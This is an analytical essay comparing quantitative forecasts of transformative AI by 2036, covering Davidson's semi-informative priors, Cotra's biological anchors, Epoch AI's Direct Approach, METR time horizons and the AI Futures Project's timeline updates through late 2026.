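The combined row is a weighted average of the versions, with each version's starting weight adjusted for how well it predicted the absence of AGI up to 2020. Without this adjustment, a forecaster would hold inconsistent beliefs, like a gambler who learns that a coin landed heads 20 times and stays just as confident that it is fair. Versions that gave early AGI the highest probability lose the most weight. For example, equal starting weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 give a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036 if the weights stay fixed, but 5.4% if they are adjusted.

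For his central estimate, Davidson relied on intuition to give a starting weight of 30% to each kind of trial and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. His low estimate of 1% leaves out computation and uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000. For his high estimate of 18%, he used 1/100, put most of the weight on late start dates, and assumed fast growth in spending and the number of researchers.

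Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible has a modest effect at Davidson's preferred inputs. Giving impossibility an initial probability of 20% reduces the calendar-year figure from 4.2% to 3.2%, and the probability of impossibility rises to 23% by 2020. But with a first-trial probability of 1/10, the same 64 failures raise it to 67%. Davidson took this as another reason to avoid such high first-trial probabilities, since a few decades of failure shouldn't persuade anyone that AGI is probably impossible.

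Davidson also tried treating AGI as several independent achievements that must all be in place, such as human-level vision, language and planning. This lowers the probability of AGI in the early decades, but because he held the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, it raises the probability in later decades. The 4.2% estimate rises to 5.4% with two components and 6.9% with a hundred.

The forecast is much lower if the forecaster knows that several components are still missing. Under Laplace's rule, one missing component has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Two independent ones have a 4% chance of both arriving, and three have less than a 1% chance. The low forecast depends heavily on assuming that the components are independent. The model would give the last three components the same odds even if the field had already solved 997 of 1,000. If one general method tends to solve many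 problems at once, the low forecast has little support.

From all these variations, Davidson concluded that decades of failure, which sceptics often cite, are a good reason to doubt very high probabilities of AGI by 2036 but cannot by themselves justify a figure below about 5%. Anyone who went lower had to believe that AGI looked extremely hard before the research began, or have evidence from outside the model. The 5% figure dates from 2021, and it falls as less time remains before 2036, as the calendar-year table shows.

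Davidson calculated that his central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. A similar proportional fall would take his high estimate from 18% to about 10%. Both figures keep his 2021 assumptions about the growth of research and spending, so they are a rough guide until someone runs the full mixture with current inputs.

### What the reviewers disputed

Open Philanthropy obtained three academic reviews of Davidson's report, one by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, one by the economist Robin Hanson and one by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Davidson replied at length to Hájek and Strasser about the most obvious weakness, which is that the report treats research as a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Discoveries build on one another, and AGI was surely less likely to be developed in 1957 than in 1997.

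He agreed that the assumption is unrealistic but denied that it has much effect on the answer. When he simulated a process in which several steps must be completed in order, the yearly chance of success started much lower, but after about 50 years it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. He expected other reasonable models to agree within a factor of two if they used the same views about difficulty, past failure and future effort. That is decent agreement for such a speculative subject, but a factor of two turns 8% into anything from 4% to 16%, so it doesn't settle whether the method puts the probability above or below ten percent.

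Another reviewer objected to using a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, though we know far more about the first. The reviewer wanted a set of weighted probability distributions and a decision rule that accounts for lack of confidence. The reviewer also wanted more allowance for unforeseen factors, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from getting AGI first.

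Davidson's reply gave an example in which preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. If four of five equally plausible distributions put AGI far away, preparing has an average value of only 3/5, so someone maximising expected value would not prepare. Someone who wants to limit the worst regret would prepare, because failing to prepare could lose 2 and preparing needlessly would lose only 1. People can therefore accept the same 8% and act differently on it, but the example is not a reason to raise or lower the 8%.

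In his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), Hanson criticizes the report's presentation. He argued that a good mathematical paper puts its assumptions and conclusions in the introduction, where a trusting reader can find them, while papers that scatter their key assumptions make the reader dig. The complaint has some force. Even Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a careful illustrated guide by a research group that studies AI trends, mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the calendar-year result for 2036. The first-trial probability used to get that result is 1/300.

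Epoch AI was broadly sympathetic to the framework but stressed how much its conclusion depends on the choice of reference classes. Reviewers had proposed quite different ones, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the long gap between Charles Babbage's designs and working computers. Davidson answered that the framework would also give alchemy an earlier start date, fewer current researchers and a higher chance of being impossible, so it need not predict success soon. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but forecasters must still use their own judgment to choose the inputs.

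Epoch AI also noted, as Davidson had, that his inputs would hardly change if the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet. The framework therefore gives no way to estimate how far the probability of TAI should differ from the 8% for AGI.

### Forecast or starting point

Davidson intended his result as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence. He compared the problem to predicting the release of the next iPhone, where a base rate is useful only until Apple announces the date. AI has no announced date, but there is plenty of evidence about what current systems can do and how quickly they are improving, which the person in isolation has not seen. In 2021 Davidson thought that the weaknesses of existing systems should lower the probability for the next few years, while surveys of researchers and Cotra's work on computation should raise it for the coming decades.

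The method does well on most of the credibility tests as a starting point. It names an event and gives a probability, and anyone can change the inputs in a public tool. The mixture makes some allowance for error. The method still lacks a back-test, though Davidson suggested collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking whether the framework would have given them well-calibrated probabilities.

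One credible method gave a probability below ten percent in 2021 with its central inputs. That probability has since fallen, unless research or computation has grown unusually fast. It is hard to defend as a complete forecast in 2026, because accepting 4.6% as a final answer means assuming that everything learned about AI's abilities since 1956 either is irrelevant or happens to cancel out.

It wouldn't take much evidence to reach ten percent. By Bayes' rule, 4.6% becomes 10% if what we observe about AI is 2.3 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The ratio has to be about 4 starting from the 2.6% in the calendar-year table, and 11 starting from Davidson's low estimate of 1%. A sceptic who starts from one of these base rates can therefore count AI's recent progress as some evidence for AGI by 2036 and still stay below ten percent, as long as the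 ratio is lower than the one required for that base rate.

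## Estimates of the computing power required

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much work is left before AI becomes transformative, which a base rate doesn't measure. She defined transformative AI (TAI) as software that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster than usual. She assumed that researchers could build it by training a big enough neural network, the type of program behind chatbots. Her forecast therefore depends on how many arithmetic operations the training would take and when anyone could afford that many.

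### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. She assumed a transformative model would need ten times as many, because the network designs of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain's.

Training such a model takes far more computation than running it for a second, because the model must learn from a huge number of examples. The number of examples needed grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Based on the proportions of existing networks, Cotra expected the model to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

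The remaining input is the effective horizon length: how long the model must act, at human speed, before one example teaches it anything. Predicting the next word takes about a second. Learning to manage a research project might take months per example. The formula is:

training operations = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

At 10^16 operations a second and 32 seconds per example, 22 trillion examples require about 7 × 10^30 operations. Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split the neural network estimate into three. She added three other comparisons with biology, for a total of six "anchors".

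| Anchor | Assumption | Rough size in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs in its first 30 years | 10^24, before an upward adjustment | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, up to 17 minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^37 to 10^38 | 15% |
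| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all our ancestors' nervous systems performed | 10^41 | 10% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the missing 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Each size in the table is the middle of a distribution that spans several powers of ten. Cotra also moved probability away from the lowest totals because GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10^23 operations and was not transformative.

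### When someone could afford it

A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, and Cotra expected that number to double every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until 2040, then grow more slowly until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the operations required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

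A rough calculation for 2036 combines these factors. After sixteen years of falling prices, a dollar buys about 8 × 10^18 operations, so the largest budget, $45 billion, buys about 4 × 10^29. If better algorithms halve the computing requirement every three years, it falls 40-fold over the period, making that budget equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^31 operations with 2020 methods.

This is close to the middle of the short-horizon anchor and several hundred times too small for the medium-horizon one. Most of the model's probability for 2036 must therefore come from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have a quarter of the weight. A forecaster who rejects both would get a figure well below ten percent from the same model.

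With all the anchors included, Cotra's best-guess inputs gave a 7.7% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 17.4% by 2036 (18% in some summaries), 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. TAI has not arrived since then, but too little time has passed to bring the original model's estimate for the mid-2030s below 10%. Even if the entire 7.7% applied to the years before the end of 2026, the chance for the following decade would be (17.4 − 7.7) ÷ (100 − 7.7), or just over 10%. Some of the 7.7% surely belongs to the years from 2027 to 2030, which makes the chance higher.

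### Cotra's revisions

In 2020, Cotra's own estimate was close to the model's output, at roughly 15% by 2036 with a median of about 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The increase from 15% to 35% for 2036 triples the odds.

The most important reason was that Cotra had lowered the bar for what a transformative model must do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because those systems would soon help build the rest. If human researchers needed ten more years to build an automated scientist, AI systems that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year. She also thought a model could learn this kind of work from short examples, since computer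 code is abundant and checking whether a program works is quick. She therefore gave more weight to the anchors that required less computing power.

Another reason was that her 2020 price for computation was out of date. Newer chips were about 2.5 times as powerful, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental rate she had used, and developers were getting about 1.5 times as much use out of each chip. Together, these changes made computation nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters predicted.

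The price correction should persuade anyone who accepts the model. The lower bar is more debatable, because it brings TAI forward only if automated AI research speeds up everything else. Cotra's 2022 figures also gave about a 10% chance of TAI by 2026, out of the 35% by 2036. If TAI has not arrived by 2026, the chance for the decade to 2036 is (35 − 10) ÷ 90, or about 28%.

Her more recent forecasts concern nearer dates and different events. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance to an AI that outperforms the top human expert in every field. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. In her post there, *I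 underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she kept the 10% for full automation in 2026 and called it a lot more likely within three or five years.

In November, Cotra (2026) went further, arguing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and that a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year. She based this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, employs Cotra, but she did not work on the assessment. Outsiders can't check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

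None of these forecasts converts directly into a probability of TAI by 2036. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warned that when the expected date is a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple the median wait. Still, someone who sees a 5% chance that a system better than every expert will arrive within a year is unlikely to give TAI less than a 10% chance over the next ten years.

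### The same model with superforecasters' inputs

Cotra might have been too optimistic about money and chips. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by keeping Cotra's anchors and replacing her other forecasts with the median answers of about 30 superforecasters from the institute's 2022 tournament.

Those forecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and spending to double every 8.4 years after that, rather than every 2 to 2.5. They thought the price of computation would take 4.1 years to halve. They were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithmic progress, which they expected to halve the computing power required every 1.6 years.

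Hadshar gave results for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so the superforecasters' 2036 figures have to be interpolated. A straight line between 3% in 2030 and 20% in 2050 gives 3 + (6 ÷ 20) × 17, or 8.1%. That is probably too high, since these curves rise slowly at first. Interpolating the logarithm of the odds instead gives 5.5%.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 17% | 46% | 78% |
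| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 5–8% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 10–14% | 32% | 71% |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 2–3% | 7% | 31% |

Cotra's 2036 figure is known, so her row can be used to check the two methods. They give 19% and 14%, and her actual figure is 17.4%, about three fifths of the way from the lower estimate to the higher one. The same position between 5.5% and 8.1% is 7%, so the model does fall below ten percent with the superforecasters' median inputs. The years without TAI since 2022 would lower the figure a little more.

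Those inputs were wrong almost immediately. By 2023, according to Epoch AI's estimates, computation was already cheaper than the superforecasters' entire 90% range for 2024, and somebody had already spent more on a training run than they expected by the end of that year. Some of them had unknowingly used outdated prices. Part of the price gap with Cotra is justified, because the question asked about retail prices and she allowed for bulk discounts. Even their forecast for algorithms was too slow, since Epoch AI estimated in late 2022 that the computation required was halving every nine months.

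The 7% estimate therefore fails the test that a forecast should not rest on refuted inputs. It also isn't what the superforecasters believed. They probably would not have accepted Cotra's anchors at all, and when asked directly about TAI they gave much lower probabilities than the model did with their inputs. The estimate is still useful for showing how slowly spending and hardware would have to grow for the anchors to give a low number.

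### Forecasts and outcomes

Cotra's inputs also underestimated the growth of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, compares them with Epoch AI's estimates for the years since 2020. By those estimates, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's inputs implied 3.6-fold. Most of the error was in algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times that Cotra assumed.

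Cotra had admitted to spending less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, which implies that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a narrow, well-defined test to overstate progress towards TAI. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction. As Astral Codex Ten notes, later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones, and her source had measured an easy one.

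Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, according to Astral Codex Ten, and her smaller errors were in the same direction as her error on algorithms. Her 2020 inputs imply a largest training run of about 7.5 × 10^26 operations in 2026. To isolate the effect of algorithms, suppose a leading run that year used only 10^26 operations.

| In 2026 | Implied by Cotra's 2020 inputs | With a run of 10^26 and Epoch AI's rate for algorithms |
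|---|---|---|
| Operations in a leading training run | 7.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 (supposed) |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 4-fold | About 700-fold, at three times a year |
| Effective compute | 3 × 10^27 | About 7 × 10^28 |

The 700-fold gain is uncertain because small errors in a yearly rate compound. But even if algorithms had only doubled in efficiency each year, a training run of 10^26 operations would still be equivalent to twice what Cotra forecast.

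These figures allow a crude update of the model. They put effective compute at about 25 times what Cotra expected for 2026. At the growth rate she forecast for this period, roughly 2.35-fold a year, the field is nearly four years ahead, about where she expected it to be in 2030. If growth returns to her forecast from now on, 2036 will correspond to the model's 2040, for which a straight line between her 2036 and 2050 figures gives a probability of about 26%. The model gave a 7.7% chance that TAI would arrive by the stage the field has already reached. Since it has not arrived, the updated probability for 2036 is (26 − 7.7) ÷ 92.3, or roughly 20%.

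That calculation is cautious because it assumes that algorithmic progress slows sharply straight away. A fuller one starts from Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development and had a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into that model in 2025, the date for AGI moved to 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. If 2030 is the median, more than half the probability falls before the end of 2036.

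Cotra's model also understated the uncertainty in its forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it uses fixed values for quantities such as the time algorithmic progress takes to halve the computing power required. Replacing these values with ranges would have made both early and late dates more likely. Since 2036 was in the early part of the 2020 distribution, this would probably have raised the probability of transformative AI by that year.

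### Objections to the anchors

The best-known critic of the anchors, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought the comparison with biology was unsound because engineers need not copy how the brain works, and someone might discover a method that makes the brain's computation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such break has happened so far and that progress has mostly stayed smooth enough to measure in effective compute. Yudkowsky's objection gives little support to a low probability, because he expected a new method to bring AI sooner than Cotra did.

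Cotra assumed that the number of training examples grows more slowly than the number of parameters. In 2022 the Chinchilla study, named after a language model, found that the two should grow in proportion to make the best use of computation. Cotra had based the size of her network on the brain, so under her method this finding increased the computation required for TAI. Commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* found that absurd, since discovering a better way to train a network can't increase the computation the old way requires. One suggested that brains are large because an animal has only one lifetime of experience to learn from, so a smaller network with far more data might do as well. Another replied that total computation predicts ability quite well however it is divided, and that larger networks learn faster from the same data. The argument about animals' lifetimes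 seems right about size, and it suggests that the brain-sized anchors, if anything, overestimate the computation required.

Whether the short-horizon anchor is still plausible matters more for 2036. Astral Codex Ten considers it ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and are still not AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, and a model trained on short examples may be able to carry out long tasks. It also seems that no one has yet used as much computation as this anchor requires. Its middle value is 10^31 operations, more than 100 times the effective compute assumed above for 2026. Effective compute would reach that level in about two years at Epoch AI's growth rate, or in about six at the slower rate in Cotra's forecast.

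Cotra's percentages are for when the computation needed for TAI becomes affordable, and a sceptic has more room to argue that TAI itself will come later. She did not model outside events that stop AI research, and one commenter on her 2022 update argued that governments could easily restrict computation, because chip factories are few, expensive and hard to hide. A regulatory delay of 20 years would outweigh every other input. Others doubted that governments would act in time. Companies might also lack suitable data, or find that some necessary skill doesn't come with scale.

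To bring the updated 20% below ten percent, a forecaster has to put the chance that affordable computation would lead to TAI by 2036 below 50%. For Cotra's 28%, that chance has to be below about 36%. Neither position is unreasonable, but a forecaster has to justify it with arguments from outside the compute model.

Some evidence now bears on one part of that argument, the claim that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold research back however many AI researchers a company can run. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the doubling of speed at Anthropic as proof against the strongest form of this claim, since the extra labour had sped up progress without running into that shortage. He thought a limit could still appear later, because some new algorithms may only work at larger scales. If so, a slowdown in spending on computing power would also slow progress in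 algorithms.

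## Extrapolations of measured AI performance

Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need, because the AI systems of 2020 were too weak to be much of a guide. Forecasters have since built models on measurements of AI systems. One model extrapolates how closely language models imitate human writing, another extrapolates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and a third extrapolates how quickly AI is taking over its own development. With their original inputs, all three put the probability of transformative AI by the mid-2030s well above ten percent, so it is useful to examine what a sceptic would have to change to get a figure below that.

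### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published a model called the Direct Approach. Like Cotra's, it compares the computation that transformative AI requires with the computation developers can afford each year. It gets the requirement from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow. The formula comes from the Chinchilla study:

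L = E + 306 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in human text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because human writing is partly unpredictable. L − E therefore measures how far the model is from perfect imitation.

The difference L − E also determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell whether a person or a machine wrote the text, because each token provides, on average, L − E units of evidence. Epoch AI argued that a model that could write an entire scientific paper without being detected could probably do scientific work, which would be transformative.

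A typical paper is 5,600 tokens long. Epoch AI's median guess is that human judges need 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, so an ideal judge should need about 105. Reaching odds of ten to one takes 2.3 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 10), which means a gap of 2.3 ÷ 105, or 0.022 per token. The least compute that gets the gap that small is about 1.5 × 10^30 operations, using about 1.6 × 10^13 parameters and 1.6 × 10^16 tokens.

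Imitating scientists word by word is probably a wasteful way to automate science, so Epoch AI treats such figures as upper bounds and adjusts them downwards, in this example to about 5 × 10^28 operations. If a leading training run in 2026 uses 10^26 operations, as supposed earlier, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2023, that run is equivalent to 2.7 × 10^27 operations with 2023 methods. The adjusted requirement is only about 20 times as large.

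The full model draws its inputs from wide distributions and runs many simulations. Its original default inputs gave a median of 2036. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its estimates for growth in spending and algorithmic progress, and its published median is now 2029. Epoch AI describes the results as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not necessarily what its staff believe.

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the original version with more cautious estimates from the 2022 tournament for algorithmic progress, current spending and growth in spending. They kept the other inputs.

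| Inputs | Median year | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, revised defaults | 2029 | about 65% | 85% | 91% |
| Epoch AI, original defaults | 2036 | about 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Tournament experts | 2052 | about 24% | 49% | 74% |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | about 18% | 38% | 66% |

The 2036 figures for the two tournament groups assume that the probability rises in a straight line from zero in 2023 to the 2050 figure. Allowing for the absence of TAI through the end of 2026 lowers the superforecasters' figure from 18% to about 15%. Their forecasts had pushed Cotra's model below ten percent, but that model also used their forecasts for the price of computation, and its brain-based requirements were mostly higher than those used here.

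Even with the superforecasters' inputs, which events have already proved wrong, this model gives a probability above the ten percent threshold. With those inputs, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.75% by the same year, defining transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year.

### METR's time horizons

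Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues at METR (2025) proposed the time horizon, which measures an AI's ability by how long humans take to do the tasks it can complete. This measure requires no theory about imitation.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and finds the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% or 80% chance of success.

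A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an AI may do much better or worse on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

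Ziegler and colleagues found that the best 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace then increased. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The leading horizon rose from about 50 minutes in early 2025 to about 12 hours by February 2026, although METR's 95% interval for the later figure was 5 to 66 hours.

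By then METR had almost run out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An update published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

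Cotra's forecast from January 2026 is a small test of the method. She explained on Planned Obsolescence that the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and that she raised this to 24 hours in case the recent acceleration was real. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. The extrapolation underestimated progress by roughly a factor of two in one year.

The 80% horizon is more relevant to replacing workers, and it is much shorter. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports that METR put it at 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, which the median forecaster had expected at the end of the year. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, or 5.75 doublings away. AI would reach that length in 23 months, in April 2028, if the horizon doubles every four months, or in 40 months, in September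 2029, if it doubles every seven.

| 80% horizon required | Doublings from May 2026 | Reached at 4 months per doubling | Reached at 7 months per doubling | Doubling time that delays it past 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.8 | 2028 | 2029 | 22 months |
| One working year | 9.3 | 2029 | 2031 | 14 months |
| Three working years | 10.9 | end of 2029 | 2032 | 12 months |
| A 40-year career | 14.7 | 2031 | 2034 | 9 months |

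These extrapolations give dates. To get a probability, a forecaster has to add uncertainty about the trend and about which time horizon would matter. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 revision, says the growth rate suggests a median of about three years to AGI, which puts well over half the probability before the end of 2036.

### The AI Futures Model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group also maintains a forecasting model that follows a sequence of milestones. At the Automated Coder stage, the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher would be worth more to the company than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating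 AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do the work of Karnofsky's PASTA.

The date of the Automated Coder matters most, because automated coding then speeds up the research that leads to the later milestones. The model originally got this date by extrapolating METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for the Automated Coder from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time to four months, and his median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

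By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some confidence in that anchor. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and adds two other ways to estimate the date.

They favour coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

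The other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extrapolated this relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning when it had just built an Automated Coder. They expected revenue growth to slow soon, to a factor of five to seven a year in their median case.

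Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because he chose the inputs for each one. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that their existing views could have influenced them.

Each author then adjusted the model's output by judgment. Kokotajlo hardly changed it. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's 2025 model, choosing a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder where the model gave December 2028, and by August he thought 2030 was the closer estimate. Brendan Halstead considered the model overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

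Halstead's figures also imply a minimum probability of TED-AI by January 2035. In half of his simulations, he capped the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI at two or five years. If that cap is independent of when the Automated Coder arrives, these simulations alone give a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

All of these forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government restrictions or deliberate slowdowns by companies. The forecasts were inconsistent about this until August, when the assumption became explicit. Their percentages are therefore higher than the actual probability of these events and cannot be compared directly with forecasts that allow for regulation.

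### Grading AI 2027 and the November revision

Lifland and Kokotajlo have checked their AI 2027 scenario against events, which few forecasters do. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, the August update put the figure at 70–90%, depending on the choice of measures and how they were combined. At 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

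That average includes measures such as benchmark scores and computing spending, which are only indirectly related to transformative AI. Coding uplift was much further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. They also acknowledged that China had not consolidated its AI projects in the way the scenario described.

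In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these estimates to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

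All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations, using measures such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They again assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The revision depends heavily on METR's largely redacted assessment of one company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of what caused the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

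A model that gave less than a 4% chance to what its authors now believe has happened was overconfident or badly specified. Progress was faster than the model predicted, but the error is also a good reason to distrust the precise dates in its replacement.

### Whether the curves keep their shape

Each of these models assumes a shape for the curve it extends. METR uses an exponential for time horizons, and found that it fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. But, as METR acknowledges, the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so the data can't exclude a later plateau.

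One plausible cause of a slowdown is the fading of a recent boost from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress accelerated temporarily as companies scaled up this training, and that the acceleration should fade in 2026 or 2027, once the training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. It hadn't faded by November 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the same rate the commentary described in January.

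The measurements are uncertain, though the trend is less so. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as its tasks became too easy. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. An error in the horizons by a factor of 2.3 changes the dates in the worked example by only five to eight months.

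The 80% horizon isn't measured independently of the 50% horizon, because METR fits the whole success curve with two parameters. In January, METR (2026) explained that an AI's 80% horizon can even fall when the AI improves on the hardest tasks, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

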